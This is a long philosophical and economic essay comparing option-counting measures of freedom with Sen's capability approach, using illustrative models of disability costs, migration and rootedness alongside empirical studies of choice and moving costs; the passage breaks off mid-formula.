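A free bus to the clinic doesn't help someone who can't climb its steps, and money can be similarly unhelpful to people who can't use what it buys. With ten coins, Marta could choose among 286 bundles of loaves, candles and notebooks. The count is also 286 for anyone else with ten coins, whatever they could do with the goods. Amartya Sen thought that a measure of advantage should be based on what people can do and be. He was criticising Rawls's primary goods, but a count of affordable bundles has the same weakness.

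### From goods to capabilities

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, imagined dividing income between two people, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. A utilitarian who wants the largest total utility would give the disabled person less income, so he would have less money and also get less utility from each amount. Sen added that a utilitarian would favour the disabled person if he gained more than the other from an extra pound when their incomes were equal. Rawls's principle for income would give him nothing extra, because he isn't short of primary goods. Equalising utility would usually help him, but not if he is cheerful by nature or has learned to expect little.

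Sen thought that a disabled man had a claim to help because he couldn't move about as other people could, even if he was cheerful. He called the ability to move about a basic capability, along with being able to feed, clothe and shelter oneself and to take part in the life of the community. An option count is consistent with Sen's view of this man, since expecting little doesn't raise anyone's score.

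Rawls worried that hard cases distract our moral perception by arousing pity. Sen replied that the problem goes far beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with health, climate, location, working conditions and body size. He accused Rawls of a kind of fetishism for treating goods as an advantage in themselves, when the advantage lies in the relationship between goods and the person who has them.

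Sen formalised this relationship in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, restate his notation in steps:

- $x_i$ is the bundle of goods that person $i$ has, such as a bicycle and a loaf.
- $c(x_i)$ lists the characteristics of those goods. A bicycle is a means of transport, whoever owns it.
- $f_i$ is a way in which the person can use these characteristics, and $F_i$ is the set of all the ways open to her.
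- $b_i = f_i(c(x_i))$ is the result, a list of functionings, which are the things she manages to do or be, such as getting to work quickly or being well nourished.

If $X_i$ is the set of bundles she could obtain, her capability set contains every list of functionings she could achieve with any of them:

$$Q_i = \{\,f_i(c(x_i)) : f_i \in F_i,\; x_i \in X_i\,\}$$

The shop example counted $X_i$, but Sen cares about $Q_i$. Two people with the same budget have the same $X_i$, but if one of them can't cycle, buying a bicycle does much less for her. The two sets can also differ in size for a single person. Adding a third bicycle gives Marta a new bundle without letting her do anything new, while she can use a single bicycle to get to work or to race.

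Conversion factors determine how much a person can do or be with a given resource. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns divides them into personal factors, such as metabolism or being able to read; social factors, such as customs and discrimination; and environmental factors, such as climate and roads. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, made a similar division into "personal, social and natural characteristics". A person with a large body or a fast metabolism needs more food, and so more income, than someone else to be equally well nourished.

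Sen took his example of a social factor from Adam Smith. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but in most of eighteenth-century Europe a day labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Appearing in public without shame therefore cost more in Smith's time than in ancient Greece. So Marta could lose this capability if her neighbours started to dress better, even if her ten coins still bought 286 bundles.

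### What disability costs

Suppose Marta's neighbour Anton also has ten coins, but has to spend four of them on equipment before he can make use of anything else. With the remaining six, he can choose among $\binom{9}{3} = 84$ bundles, or 6.39 bits, which is 1.77 bits less than Marta's 8.16. He would need fourteen coins to have as many options as she has with ten.

A fixed cost like this takes away the largest share of options from people with the least money. With five coins each, Marta would have 56 bundles and Anton four, a difference of 3.81 bits. With a hundred coins each, the difference would be only 0.17 bits.

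Researchers usually estimate the cost of disability by the standard-of-living method. They work out how much more income disabled households need to reach the same standard of living as similar non-disabled households. If a disabled household with £900 a week reports going without the same things as a similar non-disabled household with £600, for example, the estimated cost is £300. Doorley and Simon (2025) report estimates of this kind for Ireland in *Opening Statement to Joint Committee on Social Protection, Rural and Community Development*. The average cost was 52–59% of a disabled household's disposable income, or €488–555 a week, and 93% in households where someone had severe limitations.

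In the United Kingdom, *Disability Price Tag 2025* (2025), by the disability charity Scope, puts the average extra cost of disability at £1,095 a month. It compares this with the average household payment of £465 from Personal Independence Payment, the benefit meant to help with such costs, which leaves a shortfall of £630. The estimate uses a government survey, the Family Resources Survey. According to the Money and Pensions Service's *Disability Price Tag 2023* (2023), which summarises an earlier Scope estimate, interviewers ask whether a family has an item, would like it but can't afford it, or doesn't want it. The distinction matters because a family that chooses to go without a holiday isn't deprived of one. These estimates therefore rely on information about what people want, which a count of options doesn't require.

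The estimates are uncertain. Doorley and Simon warn that people may overstate or understate their disability or what they can't afford. They also compared what similar households buy to produce an equivalence scale, a set of weights for how much each extra member adds to a household's needs. The weight for an additional disabled adult was only 9% higher than for other additional adults. If a second adult added 50% to a household's needs, a disabled second adult would add 54.5%.

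The estimated poverty rate depends heavily on the method. Subtracting the standard-of-living estimate from income raises the share of disabled people at risk of poverty from 25% to between 65% and 75%, while the second method raises it by about four percentage points. Doorley and Simon put more weight on the first method because people who can't afford what they need don't buy it, so their spending doesn't reflect the need. They suggest treating the poverty rates from the second method as a lower bound. This seems right, although the results differ too much to treat the average as a precise correction to one person's budget.

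We can convert the Irish figures into bits by subtracting the cost from income, as Doorley and Simon do for poverty rates. This leaves 41% to 48% of income. With three goods that people can buy in any quantity, the loss is 3.2 to 3.9 bits, and with ten it is 10.6 to 12.9. The same hardship removes about three times as many bits in the second case because the list of goods is longer.

### Who gets the next coin?

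Suppose an assistant works for both Marta and Anton and gives each new coin to whoever would gain more bits from it. Marta's eleventh coin would add 0.35 bits to her score. The same coin would add 0.51 bits to Anton's, because it would be only the seventh he can spend freely, so he gets it. He also gets the next three, which makes their scores equal. The assistant has then fully compensated him for the cost of his equipment, even though it was only maximising the sum of their scores.

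This is better than what Sen feared from utilitarians, but it depends on Anton's cost being fixed. Suppose instead that everything he does costs him 60% more than it costs Marta, because he has to take taxis, say, and pay someone to help with each task. If both start with the same sum and can buy goods in any quantity, he has 2.03 bits fewer with three goods, however large the sum. The formula for the score shows why. His money does the work of $m/1.6$ coins, so his bits are:

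$$n\log_2\frac{m}{1.6} - \log_2 n! \;=\; n\log_2 m - n\log_2 1.6 - \log_2 n!$$

The 1.6 appears only in a term that doesn't change with $m$, so an extra coin adds as much to Anton's score as to Marta's. The assistant therefore splits the money equally, as it would if Anton had no disability.

Linear growth makes things worse for Anton. If each coin hires a person to act independently on Marta's behalf, it adds 2 bits to her score. If Anton has to pay 60% more for the same help, a coin adds only 1.25 bits to his. An assistant that maximises the total would give every coin to Marta, just as Sen's utilitarian favoured the person who got more utility out of money. Sen noted that one could also use an index of capabilities to judge claims by how much each would add to the total. Measuring capabilities instead of utility therefore doesn't protect people who convert money badly if the assistant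 simply adds up the results.

| Anton's extra cost | Bits grow logarithmically with money | Bits grow linearly with money |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (4 coins) | Anton gets the next coins until the scores are equal | Either person, since each coin adds the same |
| Proportional (60%) | Equal split | Marta gets everything |

Some real costs are fixed, and others rise with use. A ramp costs the same whether its owner is rich or poor, while the extra cost of travelling by taxi grows with the number of trips. We can't tell from an average such as £1,095 a month which pattern is more common.

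Heitzig and Potham don't simply add up people's bits. If $I_h$ is the score of person $h$, their total for everyone is:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi$ (xi) can be any positive number, and larger values give more protection to people with little power. A small gain to someone who is one bit behind counts $2^{\xi}$ times as much as the same gain to the person ahead. If $\xi = 1$ and Anton is 1.77 bits behind Marta, a small gain to him counts 3.4 times as much as the same gain to her.

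When his cost is fixed and growth is logarithmic, this only makes his four coins more urgent. In the other cases, it changes who gets the money:

- With a fixed cost and linear growth, the assistant now gives him four coins more than Marta instead of being indifferent.
- With a proportional cost and logarithmic growth, it gives him about 42% more money than Marta if there are three goods, and 53% more if there are ten. He would need 60% more to match her score.
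- With a proportional cost and linear growth, it would split 26 coins so that he gets about 15.8 and Marta 10.2. A plain sum would give her all 26. Her score is then about 20.4 bits and his 19.7, so their total falls from 52 bits to 40.

Heitzig and Potham expect an equal split when people get the same power from the same sum. They also prove how far their formula protects a person's last bit. For instance, with $\xi = 3$, if Anton and seven neighbours have one bit each, taking Anton's away lowers the total, however much the seven gain.

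But weighting can't help someone if one more coin wouldn't raise their score. Suppose Anton has only two coins and the description of the world covers only shopping. A third coin wouldn't pay for the equipment, so it would add zero bits to his score. Any weight times zero is zero, so Marta would get the coin. If there were three coins to give out, an assistant that planned ahead would give them all to Anton, because together they would add 2 bits to his score and only 0.97 to hers. If there were only two to give out, they would go to Marta at any value of $\xi$.

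The formula also depends on accurate scores. An assistant that wrongly scores Anton's options with ten coins at 8.16 bits would give him the same score as Marta and split the money equally, no matter how strongly it penalized inequality.

### Conversion factors that stay behind

Many conversion factors are specific to a place. People get more out of their money where they speak the language, where others trust them, where relatives can help and where they know which builder does good work. They may lose all of these advantages if they move.

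Suppose Marta could earn twenty coins in the city instead of ten at home. If the city shop sells the same three goods at the same prices, doubling her coins adds 2.63 bits, as it would at home. At home, her cousin looks after her father on the days she works. If she takes her father with her and pays eight coins for his care, she has twelve left to spend. She can then choose among 455 bundles, so she gains only 0.67 bits.

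Some losses are harder to make up with money. Suppose people in the city speak another language, and the notebooks there are printed courses that Marta can't read. Only two of the three goods are then useful to her, so her twenty coins buy $\binom{22}{2} = 231$ useful bundles. That is fewer than the 286 she had at home with half the money.

Marta's conversion factors also include other people's abilities, and her abilities affect what others can do with their money. Basu and López-Calva describe a 1998 model by Basu and James Foster in which someone who can't read gets part of the benefit of literacy from living with someone who can. If Marta reads her father's letters to him and then moves away, he loses that benefit, even though his income and skills haven't changed.

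A count that treats these factors as fixed overstates what such a person gains by moving and understates what others gain. Anton might do far better in a city with step-free buses, and someone whose village has distrusted her family for generations might find work more easily among strangers. Some losses are also temporary, since Marta could learn the language in a few years. Whether her score recovers depends on how far ahead the assistant looks and whether it allows for the years in between.

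### Options that nobody wants

Even with correct conversion factors, Sen's objection to counting options would remain. In the early 1990s, he found it odd to say that a person choosing among three things she considered bad, awful and gruesome was as free as one choosing among three she considered good, excellent and superb. This extends the earlier complaint about hopping and walking to whole sets of options.

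Suppose the shop adds two new kinds of candle at one coin each. Anton's six remaining coins now buy $\binom{11}{5} = 462$ bundles, or 8.85 bits, which is more than Marta had before the candles arrived. On a plain count, the candles more than make up for the cost of his equipment, even if he lights a candle only in a power cut and the new kinds make no difference to him.

Sen thinks that options matter even when people don't choose them. In *Freedom of Choice*, he points out that a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. Taking away the food would harm the person who fasts, even though he wasn't going to eat it, because he could no longer fast. Any measure based only on what people end up doing misses this. Option counting is right to include the options people don't choose, but it ignores that being able to eat is more important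 than being able to buy a fifth kind of candle.

Sen's own approach therefore needs weights, and he calls the problem of choosing them "inescapably evaluational". In the 1979 lecture, he accepted that the weights would depend partly on a society's conventions. The same difficulty arises in more formal work. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by Carmen Herrero that gives priority to the person with the least capability. Finding that person requires ranking people even when each can do things the other can't, so Herrero assumes that an index of everyone's capability is already available.

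Someone might prefer counting because it ranks any two people without an argument about what matters. But giving every option the same weight is also a judgement about value, and Foster writes of its "profound arbitrariness". Sen defines capabilities as freedoms to achieve what people value and have reason to value, and some later rules try to build that restriction into the count.

### Modelling how each person acts

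Defenders of option counting can answer Sen's first objection by improving the model of the world. Goal-attainment power, which Heitzig and Potham say was inspired by the capability approach, already has a place for each kind of conversion factor. It uses a model of what a person would do to pursue each goal, what other people would do, and how the world would respond. The part about the person could include Anton's strength and skills and Marta's local knowledge. The part about other people could include the willingness of Anton's neighbours to help and Marta's reputation in the village. The part about the world could include steps and broken pavements.

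Suppose a bus runs to the clinic, the market and the choir, and its wheelchair lift works four times out of five. Anton needs the lift and Marta doesn't. Counting the destinations within reach gives three for each of them. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, Marta's three certain goals give her 1.58 bits. Each of Anton's goals contributes $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so he has 0.94 bits. An assistant using this measure has a reason to get the lift repaired, which would close the gap without giving Anton any money.

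This seems to me a good answer in principle, but it requires a detailed model of each person. A model of how an average passenger uses the bus would give Anton the same score as Marta. Heitzig and Potham hope that statistical data about people's goals will make it unnecessary to collect data about what a particular person might want. But an assistant can't work out someone's conversion factors without learning about that person's body, relatives and standing with the neighbours, which some people would reasonably refuse to share. It would also have the least evidence about places where the person has never lived. It might have years of evidence on how people in Marta's village treat her, but only a guess about how people in the city would.

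Better modelling doesn't answer Sen's second objection, because the neutrality axiom still applies. An accurate model might show that repairing the lift would make Anton certain of reaching the clinic. But if the goal family listed both reaching the clinic and buying a particular colour of candle, the measure would count this improvement no more than an equal increase in his chance of buying the candle.

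## How does a rooted life score?

A rooted life is one whose central goods depend on living in one place for a long time and on ties that a person can't sell or take with her. Marta's arrangement with her cousin, who looks after her father while she works, is one such tie, and she could work out what a replacement would cost. But other ties have no replacement, because they consist of a position among particular people, such as being godmother to the baker's children or the person everyone trusts with the village fund. An option-counting measure can score such a life very low or quite high, depending on whether the description of the world includes those positions.

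### Eight towns and four decades

A small model shows how much this matters. The model is new, and its numbers are made up. There are eight towns, and a life lasts four decades. At the start of each decade, a person chooses a town and a role there. A newcomer has 2 roles open to her, such as customer and employee. Someone who spent the previous decade in the same town is established there and has $r$ roles open to her, because people know her. Anyone who leaves loses this standing and has to start again if she comes back.

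Ada has savings and no ties. She can afford to live in any town in any decade, but she would start as a newcomer in any of them. Ben has ties in one town, where he is already established, and he can't afford to leave it.

Suppose first that the description of the world records only where people live. Ada has eight choices in each of four decades, which makes $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible life paths, or 12 bits. Ben has one path, or 0 bits.

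Now suppose the description also records roles. In her first decade, Ada can choose among 16 combinations of town and role. In each later decade, she can stay where she is and choose among $r$ roles, or move to one of the seven other towns and choose between 2, which gives her $14 + r$ choices in all. Ben has $r$ choices in every decade. Their numbers of life paths are therefore:

$$N_{\text{Ada}} = 16\,(14+r)^3 \qquad N_{\text{Ben}} = r^4$$

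| Roles for an established resident ($r$) | Ada's bits | Ben's bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 17.75 | 13.29 |
| 20 | 19.26 | 17.29 |
| 40 | 21.26 | 21.29 |
| 80 | 23.66 | 25.29 |

If $r = 2$, long residence makes no difference and Ada is 12 bits ahead, as she was when only towns counted. Ben doesn't overtake her until $r = 40$, when he has 2,560,000 paths and she has 2,519,424.

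The threshold is so high because Ben's advantage lasts only one decade. Once Ada has lived somewhere for ten years, she has as many roles there as Ben has in his town, plus 14 elsewhere. His lead in the first decade, when he has $r$ choices and she has 16, has to outweigh hers in the other three. If the score covered only one decade, he would need 17 roles to overtake her, and if it covered two, he would need 25.

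Ben is both tied and poor, but only his poverty lowers his score. Carla, who has Ben's ties and Ada's savings, has $14 + r$ choices in every decade, so she scores higher than Ada whenever $r$ is above 2. Ties therefore don't lower a score in themselves, but over most of the table they add less to it than savings do. At $r = 20$, giving Ben savings like Ada's would add 3.06 bits to his score, while giving Ada ties like Ben's would add 1.09 bits to hers.

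### How many roles does a village have?

The value of $r$ can't be looked up, because it depends on how finely the modeller divides local roles. One modeller might list the village choir as a single role, while another might list singing in it, keeping its accounts and choosing the Christmas programme separately. Dividing each of ten local roles into four turns Ada's lead of about 4.5 bits into a narrow win for Ben, although nothing in the village has changed.

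Dividing everyone's roles equally finely wouldn't help Ben. If newcomers' roles also split into four, both scores go up by 8 bits and the gap stays the same. Ben scores higher only if an established resident has about twenty times as many roles as a newcomer, and I doubt that many villages are like that. Long residence often deepens a role instead of adding one. A list of roles may not distinguish a neighbour of thirty years from a neighbour of one year, even if only the first would lend you her car.

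The available data also give Ada an advantage. Records already exist of addresses, job titles and bank balances, but not of who could ask whom for a favour. The French philosopher Simone Weil thought that money outweighs other motives partly because it takes so little effort to think about. "Nothing is so clear and so simple as a row of figures," she wrote in *The Need for Roots*, which she finished in 1943.

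Ada's savings can buy other things too. Suppose she always has ten spare coins to spend at the shop with three goods, while Ben has none. If her shopping is independent of where she lives, it adds 8.16 bits to her score. Ben would then need 4,618 roles to overtake her.

### An option that expires

Ada can still choose to live much as Ben does, but she can't put the choice off for long. If she wants three established decades in one town, she has to stay for good in the first town she picks. The table compares moving every decade with staying.

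| Decade for which Ada has just chosen a town | Bits left, counting towns | Most established decades still possible in one town, if she keeps moving | The same, if she stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The number of bits falls by the same amount whether she moves or stays, because fewer decades remain either way. If moving is cheap, her savings are also the same. A score that counts only money and towns therefore doesn't include what she loses by moving.

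Recording roles captures only part of what Ada loses by moving. She loses some roles in the decade when she is new again. But once she has chosen a town for her second decade, she has $(14+r)^2$ paths for the last two decades whether she moved or not, because ten years' residence gives the same standing in this model as thirty. To capture the rest of the loss, the description would have to include how long she had lived in a place.

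The problem gets worse if the score always covers the next forty years, whatever Ada's age. She then has 12 bits at both twenty-five and sixty-five, so she never seems to lose anything by putting off settling down.

When Marta kept her coin until she knew whether she wanted a loaf or a candle, the shop still had both the next day. Bernanke's rule for how long firms should put off investments they can't undo also applies to settling down, but waiting to settle down uses up time that would have been part of the tie itself. A fifty-year-old can't buy a friend who has known her since she was ten, however much money she has.

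### What commitment adds

The model so far assumes that roles are available to anyone who stays long enough. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that most goals worth having depend on social forms, meaning practices that a society shares and recognises. A person can't practise medicine where nobody recognises such a profession, however good she is at setting bones. Money can help her enter a practice, but only if enough people keep that practice going. If everyone in Ben's town lived like Ada, there might be no choir for an established resident to run.

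Raz also thought that variety matters more to freedom than number. Someone choosing among hundreds of identical houses has hardly any choice compared with someone choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. By this standard, if the eight towns are much alike, most of Ada's 4,096 paths add little to her freedom.

Raz also pointed out that many people would spend a month away from their husband or wife for a job, partly because of the pay, but would be indignant if offered money simply to stay away. He thought that refusing to put a price on a marriage or friendship is part of having one. In an earlier example, a 26% increase in Marta's money made up for losing half the outcomes open to her through friendship. On Raz's view, someone who would accept that exchange has misunderstood what friends are.

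Commitment can also increase what other people offer. Suppose Ada's neighbours know that she can leave whenever she likes, and so never offer her more than half as many roles as Ben has. Ben then overtakes her at 23 roles instead of 40. If they never trust her with more than a newcomer's two roles, he overtakes her at 17. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a company benefits from the fact that others can sue it, because lenders will then believe its promises. Similarly, the neighbours may make Ben treasurer because he can't leave.

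In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) argues that commitment has a more basic role, because through it people can create reasons for themselves by an act of will. Suppose you are seeing Harry, neither of you has committed to the other, and he is in hospital with a full bedpan. Emptying it is the nurses' job, but if you had committed to him, you might have a special reason to do it yourself. Chang compares this to deciding what a new word will mean. Your decision gives the word its meaning for you, just as committing to Harry makes his needs count in your decisions in a way they didn't before.

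Chang distinguishes such commitments from promises, which need someone to receive them. You can commit to writing a book, or to Harry before he knows about it. She also considers the worry that commitments seem flimsy, because if an act of will creates the reason, another can remove it. She replies that Harry will usually have come to rely on you by the time you withdraw, so you may owe him something even after you have stopped loving him.

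If Chang is right, a commitment changes what a person has reason to do without changing what they can do. Ben's score is the same the day before he commits himself to his town and the day after. If he had savings, his score might even fall, since leaving would now mean letting people down. Yet Chang calls such commitments "arguably the most important commitments of a good life".

Chang says that it is often rational to commit and equally rational not to, so her theory doesn't imply that Ada ought to settle. It also doesn't imply that Ben is committed to anything. Someone from a long line of lawyers can drift into the law without ever committing to it, and people stay in towns in the same way. The number of decades someone has lived in a town therefore doesn't show whether they have committed to it.

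Cheshire Calhoun, in *What Good Is Commitment?* (2009), is more sceptical. As Chang reports her view, a person can live well without the kind of commitments that promises involve. Chang is inclined to agree, though she suspects that the other kind matters more. Calhoun later defined a meaningful life as one spent on ends that a person judges she has reason to value for their own sake. Tiberius (2018) quotes this definition in *Doing Valuable Time*, a review of the book where it appears. Under this definition, Ada can have a meaningful life if she values living in many places. But decades that she spends only on keeping her options open don't count towards it, because she doesn't value the options for their own sake.

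In another review of the same book, Kauppinen (2019) emphasises Calhoun's idea that people's expectations about the future shape their present. Someone who expects to leave in three years has little reason to plant a walnut tree or learn the dialect. So the option to leave can affect Ada's life in a town even if she never uses it.

### Roots and reach

Weil called being rooted "perhaps the most important and least recognized need of the human soul". In her account, people have roots when they take an active part in a community that keeps alive something of its past and some expectations for its future. They become part of it through place, birth, work and social surroundings, and she thought everyone needs several such roots.

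Philosophy Now's *A Radical Cure* gives Hannah Arendt's shorter definition of rootedness, a "place in the world, recognized and guaranteed by others", alongside Weil's. Arendt's definition is close to what $r$ was supposed to count. Ben can't give himself his roles, and Ada can't buy them, because they consist in how other people treat the person who has them.

Weil thought French factory workers had lost their roots without moving. They were paid by the piece, had to think about their wages all day, and felt at home neither in the factory nor in their own houses. An option count would rise whenever their wages did, but Weil doubted that higher wages would help much if engineers kept designing machines that wore the workers out.

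Simone Weil wrote that people with roots need more contact with the outside world, and she did not want to keep them where they were. She wanted each worker to own a house, a bit of garden and a machine, and she wanted young workers to travel. She hoped to revive the Tour de France, a journey on foot around the country that apprentices made before the railways came. Most of this would score well on an option-counting measure, since it gives workers property and lets them see more places.

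Weil's account of the need for roots is more convincing than her history. She blamed uprootedness for the fall of France in 1940, the rise of Hitler and the conquests of the Romans, which is too broad an explanation to account for any of them very well. She also claimed that rooted people don't uproot others, which is hard to believe, since many settled communities have driven out their minorities.

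The need itself may be easier to study in a narrower form, such as felt security, which people usually get from close relationships. In a forthcoming paper summarised on PhilArchive, Stephanie Collins and Liam Shields ask what larger and looser networks contribute to it. Ben may sleep better because he knows that a dozen households would take him in. A measure of reachable states would record this as a dozen more places to sleep, which is different from feeling secure.

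The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa objects to the aim of increasing people's reach. In *The Uncontrollability of the World* (2018), he argued that modern societies try to make ever more of the world visible, reachable, manageable and useful, and lose touch with it by doing so. The reachable set is almost a formal definition of what he criticises. He wants resonance instead, a relationship in which something moves a person, she responds, and the exchange changes her in a way she couldn't have planned.

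In *Tuning Back to the World* (2026), an interview with Cosenza and Gifuni, Rosa says that nobody can produce resonance on demand. He was full of excitement before two Pink Floyd concerts and felt nothing at either. Each ticket added hearing the band to his reachable set, but not being moved by it. He also says that people who install more home locks, cameras and alarms feel less safe, but he doesn't cite a study, and the explanation may be that frightened people buy more alarms.

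Rosa's argument only partly supports staying in one place. He says time pressure is the greatest obstacle to resonance, and compares modern life to always being on the way to the airport, when you would have to ignore even someone you might fall in love with. He also blames competition and fear. But savings can reduce all three. Someone with a year's rent in the bank can turn down overtime and has less to fear from losing her job. Rosa has also moved away from the idea that people need to preserve a stable identity, and now stresses that they change. A stranger in a new town might be more open to change than someone who has attended the same church for forty years.

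### The case for savings

The best argument for ranking Ada above Ben, as the option count does, is that she can settle down but he can't leave. People who want roots don't always find the right place the first time. Suppose half of all towns suit Ada, and she needs a decade in a town to find out whether it does. Her decades as a newcomer are worth nothing, and each established decade is worth 10 in a town that suits her and nothing in one that doesn't. If she had to stay in her first town, she could expect 15, from an even chance of three good decades. If she can move on whenever a town turns out wrong, she can expect 21.25.

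The gain depends on how bad the wrong town is. If an established decade there is worth 4 instead of 0, she can expect 21 if she has to stay and 22 if she can leave. Savings are most valuable to people who would be miserable in the wrong place, who are also the people a defender of roots should most want to help.

Many people in Ben's position aren't rooted. Ben may love his town so much that no amount of money would persuade him to leave, or he may have been trying to get out since he was eighteen. He has $r^4$ paths in either case. Researchers can partly distinguish the two cases with surveys, but someone who has never been able to leave may have learned not to want to.

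Raz's argument about social forms supports leaving as well as staying. Some practices exist only in villages, but many more exist only in cities. A deaf woman may need to live in a large city to find enough people who sign. A gay man may have fewer roles open to him after thirty years in a hostile village than on his first evening in the capital. The model gave every established resident the same $r$, which makes places that have always treated their residents unequally look better than they are.

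Praise of roots has also helped the powerful to keep people in place. The English settlement law of 1662 let parish officers send poor newcomers back to the parish where they legally belonged, which Adam Smith condemned as a violation of natural liberty. South Africa's apartheid government declared that Black South Africans belonged to ethnic homelands, and used this to deny them citizenship and keep them out of the cities. In 1897 the French nationalist Maurice Barrès published a novel about the harm of leaving one's native province. André Gide replied that he had been born in Paris to parents from two different regions, and asked where he was supposed to put down roots.

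Cooperman (2021) says in *Uprooted by Modernity* that French conservatives have similarly adopted Weil's own book to support a xenophobic nationalism. Weil had seen this danger. She wrote that a few conservatives really wanted workers to have roots again, though they imagined a partly fictitious past, while the rest wanted to keep the working class as it was. As Cooperman describes it, Weil's own life was closer to Ada's. She worked in car factories, in fields and on fishing boats, never quite fitting in, and Gide called her the patron saint of all outsiders.

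Someone also has to decide which lives count as rooted. *If acceleration is the problem, then resonance* (2019), a discussion of Rosa's work, warns that ideals of an authentic life can become arbitrary or even oppressive, because it is unclear why a philosopher should decide whose life is authentic. It also gives Rosa's reply, that without any idea of a good life, "alienation" is just a name for things we don't like. Critics have called his theory paternalist, a charge that *Hartmut Rosa's Critical Theory of Resonance versus Acceleration* tries to answer. Rosa says that one person may find resonance in Beethoven and another in Metallica, and he doesn't prescribe either. This seems a fair defence of Rosa, but it wouldn't justify an official in deciding that Ben was better off without the bus fare.

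Talk about roots may also distract from poverty. In *Antidotes to Alienation*, Grama asks whether we should worry about alienation instead of inequality, since rich and poor are equally at risk of exhaustion. But the rich are better able to do something about it, since someone like Ada can take a year off and someone like Ben can't.

Savings would help Ben leave if he is stuck, or stay and fix the roof if he is rooted. Schelling's example suggests the main exception. Suppose Ben has 40 roles, and his neighbours halve them once they learn that he could afford to leave. He would then have $(14+20)^4$ paths instead of $40^4$, and his score would fall by almost a bit. I think neighbours who have known him for thirty years are unlikely to do this.

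## What do people do when they gain money or the chance to move?

Researchers have studied people who gained cash, a wider choice or a reason to leave town. None of the studies below calculated an option count and compared it with how people's lives went, so the evidence on these measures is indirect. We can at least see whether people value money and mobility in the way the measures imply.

### Choosing between menus

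In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals. Two otherwise identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, each need a low-risk operation and four days' recovery, but their insurance plans cover different hospitals. Each hospital has percentage ratings for staff and for comfort. In each of 15 comparisons, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which man had the better plan all things considered.

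The researchers matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 rules. When the question was about freedom, 68% of participants best fitted a rule based mainly on the number of options. When the question was which plan was better, only 16% fitted such a rule and 37% fitted one based on the best hospital, but no single rule fitted more than 14% of people.

The table gives the share of participants who thought the larger menu offered more freedom, and the share who thought it was the better plan.

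| Larger menu compared with smaller | More freedom | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a clearly different hospital | 75% | 60% |
| Adds a nearly identical hospital | 73% | 52% |
| Adds a very bad hospital | 55% | 25% |
| Has three mediocre hospitals instead of one very good one | 69% | 16% |

The first two rows suggest that the problem of the red and blue cars hardly bothers people when they judge freedom. Participants were more divided over Sen's example of hopping and walking. They compared two men who each had a menu of one hospital, one rated 80% on both scales and the other 60%. Pattanaik and Xu's axiom requires that the men be equally free, and 55% of participants said they were, but 42% thought the man with the better hospital had more freedom.

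Many participants also valued having more choice even when it didn't improve their best option. They called a menu the better plan because it offered more freedom, even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's. People made this judgment in 48% of the cases where they could, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The share fell to 27% when the larger menu's best hospital was worse than the other's. Ferreira and colleagues report that 85% of participants made this judgment at least once, but each had about seven opportunities, and someone answering at random would have had a 94% chance of making it at least once.

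Participants judged for other people, had nothing at stake, and never saw more than three hospitals on a menu. Ferreira and colleagues mention a 2020 laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux in which people valued a menu less than their favourite item on it, perhaps because they feared choosing badly. The survey supports counting options as an account of what people mean by freedom, but most of the same people stopped counting them when they judged which man was better off.

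People may also overestimate how much they will enjoy keeping their options open. In 2002 Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported an experiment with photography students at Harvard. Each student made two prints and gave one up. Some could swap prints over the next few days, while the rest had to decide for good. In an option count, the first group had one bit left and the second had none, but the second group ended up liking their prints more. Other students didn't foresee this, and about two-thirds of those offered a choice wanted the version that allowed swaps. Lottie Bullens and colleagues suggested one reason in 2011, when they found that people kept thinking about decisions they could still reverse.

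Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely (2004) found that people will give up earnings to keep options they have little use for. In their computer game, a player had 100 clicks to use in three rooms. Clicks inside a room earned small sums of money, and each change of room used up a click. In one version, the door to a room shrank while the player was elsewhere and eventually disappeared. Players in that version switched rooms more often to keep the doors open, and according to Ariely's later book they earned about 15% less. An assistant that scored its user by the number of open doors would have encouraged the extra switching.

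Some of the switching may have been sensible, since the players didn't know at first that all the rooms paid about the same on average. Both experiments also used students and small stakes, so they are weak evidence about decisions such as where to live. Someone who can't leave a violent home is unlikely to grow to like it the way they might grow to like a photograph they can't return.

### The price of staying

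Only about 3% of Americans move to another state each year, although pay and unemployment differ widely between regions. *New Developments in Understanding Why People Do Not Move* (Ransom, 2026) reviews economists' explanations. The traditional one is that moving is a heavy burden, and much of that burden isn't financial.

*The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions* (Kennan and Walker, 2011) gives the best-known estimate of the cost of moving. Using data from a long-running survey of young Americans, it models how white men with a high-school education chose a sequence of places to live, based mainly on the income they could expect in each. Few of them moved, even when they could have earned more elsewhere. To explain this, the model needed a moving cost of about $312,000 (in 2010 dollars) for the average mover.

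That figure is hard to interpret. In the model, everyone considers every location in each period, and each location has a random extra attraction that changes from period to period. With so many chances for somewhere else to look attractive, people would move constantly unless moving cost a great deal. Howard (2024), in *Moving Cost Magnitudes in Moving Cost Models*, also notes that if the random attractions count as part of the cost, the average cost of moving is negative, because people tend to move when somewhere else has become unusually attractive to them.

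Howard proves that the average cost in such models depends on how hard it is to predict where people will live next. In a simple case, everyone moves with probability $m$ in each period, and movers are equally likely to go to any of $k$ places. The average cost is then:

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{\mu}\left[\ln k + \ln\frac{1-m}{m}\right]$$

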